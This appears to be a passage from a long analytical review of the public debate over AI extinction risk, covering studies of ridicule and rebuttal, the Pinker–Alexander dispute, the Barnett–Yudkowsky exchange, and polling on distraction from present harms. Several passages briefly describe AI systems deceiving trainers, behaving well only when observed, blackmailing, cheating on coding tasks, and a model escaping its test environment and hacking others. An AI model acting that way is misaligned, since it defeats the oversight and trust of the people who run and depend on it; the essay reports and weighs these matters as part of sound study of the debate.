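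Other editors often agreed with him, and complaints about his removals failed. That could mean he was following the rules, or that like-minded editors protected him, as TracingWoodgrains believes. The essay can't show which is true with a few examples from 200,000 edits, especially without a comparison with other busy editors. It also guesses at his motives, in what it calls "a breakup story".

Wikipedia's sourcing rules have a weakness whatever Gerard's motives are. Its editors don't accept RationalWiki as a source, because anyone can write it, but they do accept magazines whose reporters may have learned a story from RationalWiki. Gerard saw the problem himself when he was active on LessWrong, where he wrote that anyone a newspaper had ever quoted would "laugh hysterically in horror" at the idea of newspapers as reliable sources.

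### Does refusing to argue work?

Experiments give little support to the belief that rebuttals make people more stubborn. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave more than 10,000 Americans corrections to misleading political claims on 52 subjects. They found no subject on which a correction reliably pushed people further towards the false claim. SneerClub's members may still be right that rebuttals harden the committed opponents they meet online, but other people are usually reading too.

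Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) tested silence more directly in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*. In six experiments with 1,773 people, mostly about vaccination, participants encountered a science denier's message with or without a reply from someone defending the science. The message did the most damage when nobody replied. Rebuttals reduced the damage but did not always remove it. Refusing to debate therefore makes sense when it stops a claim from reaching an audience, but it is a poor choice once the audience is listening.

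By mid-2023, newspapers around the world had reported the extinction argument, so SneerClub could no longer keep it from the public. Vaccination also differs from AI in that Schmid and Betsch knew which speaker had the science wrong, while experts are divided on extinction from AI.

### Insults and satire

The best-known experiment on rudeness is about nanotechnology. In *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Ashley Anderson, Dominique Brossard and colleagues showed a representative sample of 1,183 Americans the same balanced blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that kill germs but may harm the environment. The comments below it made similar points, but some participants saw a civil version and others saw commenters insult one another, for example by calling people who disagreed idiots.

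The insults widened the gap in perceived risk between people who already supported nanotechnology and people who didn't, though they did not make people in general think nanosilver more or less risky. They also widened the gap between religious and less religious readers. Both effects were statistically detectable but small, and came from a single reading. The magazine *Popular Science* nevertheless cited the study when it closed most of its comment sections in 2013.

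If the result carries over to AI, mockery would mostly harden existing opinions. But few of the participants knew much about nanosilver, and the insults came from strangers on both sides. SneerClub's readers, by contrast, have chosen to read one side, and most know who is being mocked. The experiment is a better model for a newspaper reader who finds rationalists and their critics arguing in the comments than for anyone on the forum.

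Satire can persuade people when it contains information. In 2014 the comedian John Oliver staged a "statistically representative" climate debate on television, with three people who doubted that humans are warming the planet facing 97 who accepted it. Paul Brewer and Jessica McKnight showed the segment to students in an experiment published in 2017. Students who saw it were more likely than those who watched something else to believe in global warming and to think that most scientists agreed. Anderson and Becker (2018) tested an ironic video from *The Onion* about a scientist struggling to run a global-warming hoax. The video made climate change seem more certain and more serious to viewers who hadn't considered it important.

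Both jokes mocked people who denied a danger, and Oliver's depended on a real scientific consensus. There is no such consensus about AI extinction for a comedian to stage. SneerClub also mocks the people who warn of the danger, and we can't tell from the climate studies whether that would make the danger seem smaller.

The targets of irony can also take it literally. Heather LaMarre and colleagues (2009) showed 332 students a clip of Stephen Colbert, a liberal comedian who played a pompous conservative. Conservatives found him as funny as liberals did, but were more likely to think that he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said. Similarly, when SneerClub's sidebar used Yudkowsky's passage about bullies, some LessWrong users read it as SneerClub's honest description of itself, and a moderator had to tell them it was sarcastic.

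### People who keep quiet

Ridicule may affect onlookers more than its targets. In *Jeer Pressure* (2000), Leslie Janes and James Olson had students watch a comedian who made fun of another person, of himself, or of nobody in particular. Students who saw someone else ridiculed were more likely to go along with what they believed their peers thought, and more afraid of failing.

The German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann had proposed a broader version of this idea, the spiral of silence, in 1974. People watch for signs of which opinions are gaining ground, and those who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look rarer than it is, so still more people hide it.

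People are usually only slightly more willing to voice an opinion when they think others share it. Jörg Matthes and colleagues (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of about 0.10, which accounts for roughly 1% of the differences in people's willingness to speak. The correlation was about as strong online as offline, and stronger when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about matters that affected them personally.

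A researcher worried about AI would therefore probably have more to fear from colleagues' disdain, which David Krueger remembers from academia, than from strangers' jokes on Reddit's SneerClub. People can also fall silent without any rudeness. Sad anon left a forum that insisted on courtesy, after seeing other users upvote racist comments and downvote the replies.

Scientists may also soften their findings to avoid sounding alarmist, as Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), which compares earlier forecasts with later outcomes. The sea, for example, rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the UN climate panel's central projection had been under 2. In 2007 the panel left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its main estimates of sea-level rise because scientists could not yet model them well. Brysse and colleagues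 call this pattern "erring on the side of least drama" and attribute it to scientific norms of restraint and detachment, which make dramatic results seem suspect. They add that accusations of alarmism from outside may have strengthened the habit.

Their study examines historical cases, so it can't measure how much of the error came from caution and how much from poor models. They could at least compare the forecasts with later measurements of the sea, which nobody can do with a forecast of extinction. Norms about discussing extinction also vary among people who work on or write about AI. A professor might once have lost standing by mentioning it, while a writer on LessWrong could gain standing by defending an alarming estimate well.

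There is one hint that machine-learning researchers held back. Many estimated the probability of catastrophe in the private 2016 survey, but the subject was still missing from the field's technical agendas in 2020. Fear of ridicule could explain the difference, but so could the ordinary habit of leaving guesses about the distant future out of technical papers.

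## What the camps disagree about: forecasts, values or each other's motives

Two people who argue about AI and extinction may expect different futures, or expect the same future and judge it differently. They may also doubt each other's honesty. The distinction matters because new evidence can change a forecast but can't settle how much risk to accept, and someone who thinks a speaker is lying will probably distrust the speaker's evidence too.

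### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement by analysing interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose host talks to scientists and technology executives for two or three hours at a time. They used nearly all of its first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

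The models sorted premises into five types: current facts ("AI can write software"), forecasts ("AI will soon write all software"), claims about cause and effect ("Programmers will lose their jobs as a result"), value judgements ("that would be a disaster") and definitions, such as a statement of what counts as intelligence. For 76% of the conclusions, the models also had to supply at least one premise that the guest had left unsaid.

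Of the 209 conclusions about extinction, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82% of these pairs, compared with 37% for conclusions about employment and 26% for those about human relationships. The researchers then used the models to look for the root disagreements in each pair, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

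| What the speakers disagree about | Extinction | Employment | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

The 33.4% counts every disagreement in the relationships debate, while the other figures count only root ones.

On extinction, the guests mostly disagree about what AI will do and why. Current facts made up 38.6% of their premises but only half that share of their root disagreements. On employment, they disagree most about whether new jobs will replace old ones, as they have in the past.

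Disagreements about relationships were more often about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion chatbot company, said that the chatbots reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements but thought human company was better, and measuring loneliness further would not resolve that objection. This part of the study is small, however, so the difference could be due to chance.

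Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes, are one pair that illustrates the method. LeCun argued that an AI trying to manipulate you will have to get past your own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever and will work like a spam filter. He also argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

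Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that to guarantee it, engineers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it bug-free for a century or more, while the system rewrote itself. They would have no chance to correct a mistake that caused extinction.

Koçak and colleagues find three root disagreements between the two men: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether many well-behaved AIs could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that nobody survives. Koçak and colleagues see no clash of values, since both men consider extinction unacceptable.

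LeCun says the risk is manageable, and Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee safety. Both could be right. Airlines manage the risk of crashes, but they can't guarantee that no plane will ever crash. Whether a small, permanent chance of extinction is tolerable is a question of values, and the two men might well answer it differently.

The results may also not apply to everyone in the wider debate. Fridman chose the guests, and his conversations tend to be about science and technology, which probably favours arguments about mechanisms over arguments about justice or power. Guests left values unstated more often than any other type of premise, so the models had to infer many of them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but a sensible reconstruction can still differ from what a guest meant.

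Koçak and colleagues cite an experiment that gives the main finding some independent support. Josh Rosenberg and others brought together experts with opposing views for months of structured discussion, and they also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal beliefs. Yet the experts hardly moved towards each other, so a disagreement about the world can be as hard to resolve as one about values.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

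Koçak and colleagues deliberately made no claims about why people argue as they do. Two well-known writers quarrelled about this question, as well as about AI, in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has long doubted the extinction argument, to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs. Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

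In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls an earlier disagreement by email in 2022, in which he and Alexander were more impressed by the abilities of GPT-3, an early language model, while Pinker was more impressed by its blunders.

Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment.

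Alexander answers that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will overtake people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has given a good reason why it should stop just below human ability.

He also argues that mental abilities tend to go together. Psychologists call this pattern *g* in humans, and they have found something like it in rats and other animals. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training for each task.

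Alexander also answers by pointing to Pinker's record of predictions. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would still fail at sums such as adding one trophy to two on a table. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". An unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

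Alexander has clearly been right about capabilities so far. But the mathematics doesn't settle Pinker's point about experiments, because a proof needs no laboratory, while a machine that had designed a new disease would have to test it. Researchers can study how far reading and simulation can replace such trials. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania published an email discussion with Pinker that began from a related doubt, that successive gains in intelligence may add less and less to what a mind can do.

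Part of the dispute is about the word "intelligence". In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviewed the philosopher Tim Crane, who thinks the idea of intelligence is itself a problem and that arguments about it hide more important ones. He may be right, but the case that AI is dangerous can be made without the word. People can instead test whether a system could break into a bank or run a factory unaided.

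Pinker also doubts that greater intelligence brings a desire for power, a question covered in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast interview with him. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, summarises Alexander's view that machines can acquire goals their builders never intended. Pinker replies that we are protected because AI relies on chips and electricity that people produce, but Alexander expects people to hand over control. This last disagreement is partly about a forecast of what companies will do, and anyone can watch how much of their supply chains they automate.

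### A chain of six steps

Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". He lists six things that would all have to happen, as an abridged Chinese version of his essay, 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), sets out:

1. Someone builds a superhuman AI that can invent lethal, self-spreading nanotechnology.
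2. It adopts the goal of killing everyone.
3. It hides this from its engineers and escapes their control.
4. It obtains the physical means to kill more than eight billion people.
5. It overcomes resistance from governments, armies, other AIs and the public.
6. It carries out the whole plan in an unpredictable world.

If all six steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% to produce a 30% chance of extinction, because 0.82 to the sixth power is about 0.30. This calculation is a useful check on anyone who names a high figure without thinking about the steps.

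Multiplying the probabilities of the listed steps works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A machine capable of the first step would be much better at the third and fourth than any machine today. The list also assumes one specific weapon, so the probability of every other route has to be added to the total. In *AI 2027*, the 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote and Pinker quotes, the AI uses biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, the forecast's most likely year, was only six weeks away, although the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

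The calculation is also much less damaging to lower estimates. An estimate of 5%, which effective altruists would consider more than enough to act on, requires a probability of only about 61% at each step. Optimists also rely on long arguments. Across all the topics Koçak and colleagues studied, optimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.47 premises, compared with 5.85 for pessimistic ones.

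Pinker and Alexander's clearest disagreement about values is over whether to care about AI suffering. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such concern "depraved", while Alexander compares people who dismiss it to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. They might agree even on this if they knew whether an AI can feel anything.

### Honour and community

Other passages have nothing to do with AI. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others say, that people fear AI only because they are male, or that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. He wanted to read Pinker's sentences to him on stage, ask "Really?" after each one, and watch him squirm.

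Pinker apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's integrity. He said he had never publicly disagreed with Alexander, let alone called him names. He still considered most doomer scenarios preposterous, but said that attacking an idea was different from attacking a person.

Alexander had objected to remarks about a group, but Pinker replied mainly that he had made none about Alexander himself. Pinker had criticised the group, though. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and EA communities.

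He was criticising a method, the habit of piling one doubtful assumption on another. In 2026 he turned that criticism into the six-step sum, which readers can check. The words in brackets add nothing to the criticism, and they encourage readers to judge an argument by who its supporters associate with.

Alexander had once been much less concerned with Pinker's conduct. In a 2019 passage quoted on a page titled *Steven Pinker*, he wrote that "respect" was the wrong thing to ask about, and that Pinker was "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" for readers to evaluate. This is good advice for readers who have time to evaluate the ideas. But a remark about lifestyles can lower a group's standing with people who never read its ideas, so Alexander had some reason to answer it.

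The drawback was that he drew attention to the fight. Robbins points out that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and complains that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" without knowing what they are quarrelling about.

### What would count as evidence

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate human work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they attack Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for offering parables instead of evidence.

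Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI preferences nobody intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could shape people only through the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life. They think training is more like upbringing, because it adjusts every connection in a network directly. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

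Barnett and colleagues think the bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, flattery and cheating on coding tasks, looks human, not alien. Their main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory seems to fit any observation. When an AI behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as evidence for it, and when the AI behaves well, they say it may only be playing a part. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

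The comparison relies on our long experience with colleagues, hardly any of whom poison people, but nobody has similar experience with machines more capable than humans.

The best reply came from a commenter on the EA Forum, where another user had reposted the essay. The commenter argued that some dangers may not appear until a system is very capable. For example, an AI can't deceive its trainers strategically until it can work out that deception would help it. If so, both theories predict mostly friendly behaviour from weaker models, so observing it does little to favour either. The commenter added that when researchers do produce deception in the lab, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

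Another commenter replied that having human motives would not make an AI safe, because a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous.

These replies explain why good behaviour today is weak evidence, but they also make it hard to say what would be strong evidence before it is too late. The answer depends on whether there will be a period when AI is powerful but not yet able to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a gap between AI that is too weak to kill everyone and AI that can, so they think safety methods must work on the first try once AI crosses it. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and argue that AIs of similar power would give people time to notice faults and correct them.

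LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about the same thing, and each side could commit to a prediction in advance. Barnett and colleagues' view gains support if models become more reliable as they become more capable, including when they have no sign that anyone is testing them, while Yudkowsky and Soares's view gains support if models behave well only under observation.

### Whom to trust

Some suspicions about motives are testable too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) addresses three suspicions that ethics critics and Andreessen had already raised about AI companies' warnings of extinction: hype, distraction and regulatory capture.

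Alexander answers that experts with no ties to these companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers by Grace and colleagues, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, which is good evidence that many of them mean what they say. They may still benefit, since a sincere warning can also be good publicity.

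Nobody can yet observe what a system far more capable than today's would do, and most people can't assess the technical arguments themselves, so they have to decide whose judgement to rely on. Past forecasts help only a little. Alexander was right that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures, but that forecast was about ability, and extinction also depends on what the machines would pursue. Yudkowsky has studied that question for decades, yet Barnett and colleagues say he and Soares did not foresee that models as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly.

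## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Critics of the extinction argument dispute its truth and also object to its effects. They think attention is limited, so people who worry about a hypothetical catastrophe will do less about the harm AI is already causing. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial ended by calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it. Even before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from more pressing problems.

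### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, pieced the argument together from articles, blog posts and interviews, because critics had rarely set it out in full. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, where they argue for regulating themselves.
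3. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

A linking premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract people from dealing with present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues doubt all of them. One of the group, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

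Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this growth, and they think ChatGPT caused both the growth and the fear. They are probably right about 2023, but the idea that fear of extinction drives investment fits earlier years better, since Bostrom's warnings partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that extra money could pay for work on both extinction risk and present harms.

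Executives have a large say in AI policy. Tobacco and energy executives also had a large say in policy, though they usually played down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that executives owe their influence to existing power and resources, and that warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulating companies now. The tobacco comparison shows that executives can gain influence without warning that their products are dangerous, but such warnings might still give them more.

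There is little evidence either way on whether companies steer the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues mention that in February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, but one apology is weak evidence of a company's strategy. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, is a better counterexample. He made the distraction argument himself, which would be odd if talk of extinction helped every AI company.

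Swoboda and colleagues cite laws on deepfakes and other present harms as evidence against the claim about politicians. They also object to the linking premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum, since a rule meant for today's systems may also make later ones safer. They concede that "some" distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might spend a budget on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

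The argument also combines three claims that need separate evidence. Talk of extinction might make the public care less about present harms, lead lawmakers to neglect them, or draw money and researchers away from work on them. Voters can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, now says he was wrong to worry that talk of extinction would draw attention from present harms. In remarks quoted in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he says he thinks this fear has proved unfounded both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since 2023, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

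### What headlines do to readers

The best evidence is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the stories would differ in subject but not in style.

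Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table gives the average difference between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group. Asterisks mark differences that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
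|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction for multiple testing matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

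The headlines about extinction made AI seem somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one figure in the table supports the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). Study 3, which was larger, did not replicate this result. Based on the published figures, its margin of error was roughly 0.3 points either way, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among its participants. But those participants were all American, while half of those in Study 2 were British, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

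The LessWrong post overstates the evidence when it says the extinction headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. They did in Study 1, but the increase in Study 3 was smaller and was not statistically significant after the correction.

In every group in Study 3, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Some participants may have used the scale to express general concern.

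These ratings measure concern, which is not the same as attention. Participants could give every risk the highest score, so they never had to choose between them. Someone who still rates biased software as a serious problem may spend more time reading about superintelligence. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

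The experiments also tested only a single exposure, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Longer exposure can change beliefs about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event where 89 people heard a talk followed by a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, with the largest changes among those who had known least about the subject. But people who choose to attend such a talk are hardly typical, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests. The reported changes also concern only existential risk, so they don't show whether anyone came to care less about bias or surveillance.

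A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that talk of present harms might reduce concern about extinction, even if talk of extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms, and that this needs a separate test.

### Searches, grants and laws

No comparable experiments exist for money and legislation, so the evidence is limited to comparisons of what happened before and after the pause letter and the extinction statement in spring 2023. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of Google searches up to late 2023. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and several prominent ethics critics rose after the spring. The analyst also tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of general interest in AI. Greater interest in extinction was associated with slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and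 slightly fewer for copyright. For most subjects, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero.

This evidence is weak because ChatGPT was making people curious about all aspects of AI. Searches about bias could have risen even if talk of extinction was holding them back. The statistical model controls for general interest in AI but not for other events that might have affected both kinds of search. People also look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

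Grants to well-known ethics organisations also grew. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. But foundations often decide on grants months ahead, and the figures would leave out any small organisation that never found a funder. They also don't show whether ethics research received a smaller share of a growing total.

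Researchers' time is even harder to track. Safety and ethics researchers mostly work in separate venues, so someone who joins one field might never have considered the other.

Critics have one good example in Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where three of the four discussions of risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit, where governments discuss global warming before the loss of local habitats because they have to solve global warming together. This reasonably explains the agenda, although misinformation and the trade in surveillance software also cross borders.

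President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that month that talk of extinction distracts legislators, called the order comprehensive. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues count the veto as evidence against the distraction claim, but the evidence is ambiguous because legislators had already spent months on the bill.

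Lawmakers continued to act on present harms after three years of extinction warnings. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder on the EA Forum, mentions a Californian law on companion chatbots, a bipartisan US Senate bill to ban them for minors, and Britain's extension of its Online Safety Act to chatbots. Teenagers' deaths and a scandal over sexualised images had made these issues urgent. These measures show that legislators could still respond to visible harms, but they are weaker evidence about harms that rarely make the news.

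### Which warnings get people to act

Other researchers have asked whether talk of extinction prompts people to act. Their results don't directly support the distraction argument, because such talk could fail to prompt action without making anyone care less about present harms. If nobody acts on a warning, it might even do little to distract people.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

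Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they respond more to what they can relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't compare them. It also measured which messages people preferred, not whether they acted, and some theme had to rank last. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

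Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. It set out its plans in a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in March 2026 the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction did badly in both studies, but jobs came first in one and well behind the environment in the other, so a message won't necessarily work just because it concerns people's everyday lives.

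The essay argues that the same pattern appears outside the laboratory. About 300 people attended the largest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, while a petition in one Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition is much easier than attending a protest, and the pause letter drew far more signatures than the town's petition. The residents also had a specific project to stop and a local authority that could stop it.

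Making a threat seem closer may not help either. In March 2024 Anil Menon and a colleague told different groups of Americans that AI threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that those given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given later ones.

A real incident may be more persuasive than a date. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm Engagious held with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its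 restricted test environment and hacked others, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them. But the script had also changed in other ways, and focus groups are too small to show how the country would react.

Engagious recommends starting with present harms and moving on to catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues also accept that AI could cause extinction but would rather campaign on jobs and children. This is almost the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction drew attention from present harms, because people worried about extinction are choosing to talk about those harms. Ethics critics might still object if campaigners treat present harms mainly as a way to bring up catastrophe.

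### The autumn of 2026

Until the summer, many Americans who thought extinction likely did not seem to treat AI as a top political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. If talk of extinction was drawing attention from other concerns, it had not made AI a priority for most voters.

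In September there was a wave of public warnings about AI systems acting on their own. By mid-month, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a poll in which most Americans feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. Jain had asked the much stricter question of whether extinction was likely, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure how far opinion moved.

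The autumn was still a useful natural test, because people were exposed to far more than five headlines. If fear of extinction displaces other worries, fewer people should have said that AI was harming their everyday lives. But in a Quinnipiac University poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. Worry about work had also been growing alongside the extinction debate. In a Pew survey reported by TechSpot, 71% of Americans said in June that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier.

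Fear of extinction may also be less of an obstacle to action than the message tests suggest. A campaign volunteer writes in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* that voters on the doorstep had become much more willing to discuss extinction within about six months. Canvassers tend to remember their good conversations, but the message tests of 2025 and early 2026 came before the incidents and warnings that made the danger seem real to Engagious's participants.

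The polls provide less evidence about the particular harms that ethics critics emphasise. "Present harms" can mean a lost job or a higher electricity bill as well as a wrongful arrest. Engagious lists jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy as the current problems to raise first, and inequality was among the weaker themes in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. Discrimination by facial recognition software could therefore lose public attention even if concern about present harms as a whole holds steady or grows. Jobs and data centres may draw away more of that attention than extinction does.

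## How platforms and venues separated the audiences

People can compare arguments about extinction with arguments about present harms only if they come across both, which depends partly on where the communities gather. Several communities have moved since 2020. A group that moves is likely to keep its committed members but lose its casual visitors. Its members will probably meet fewer opponents by accident, and reporters who watch the old site will probably stop seeing the group unless they go looking for it.

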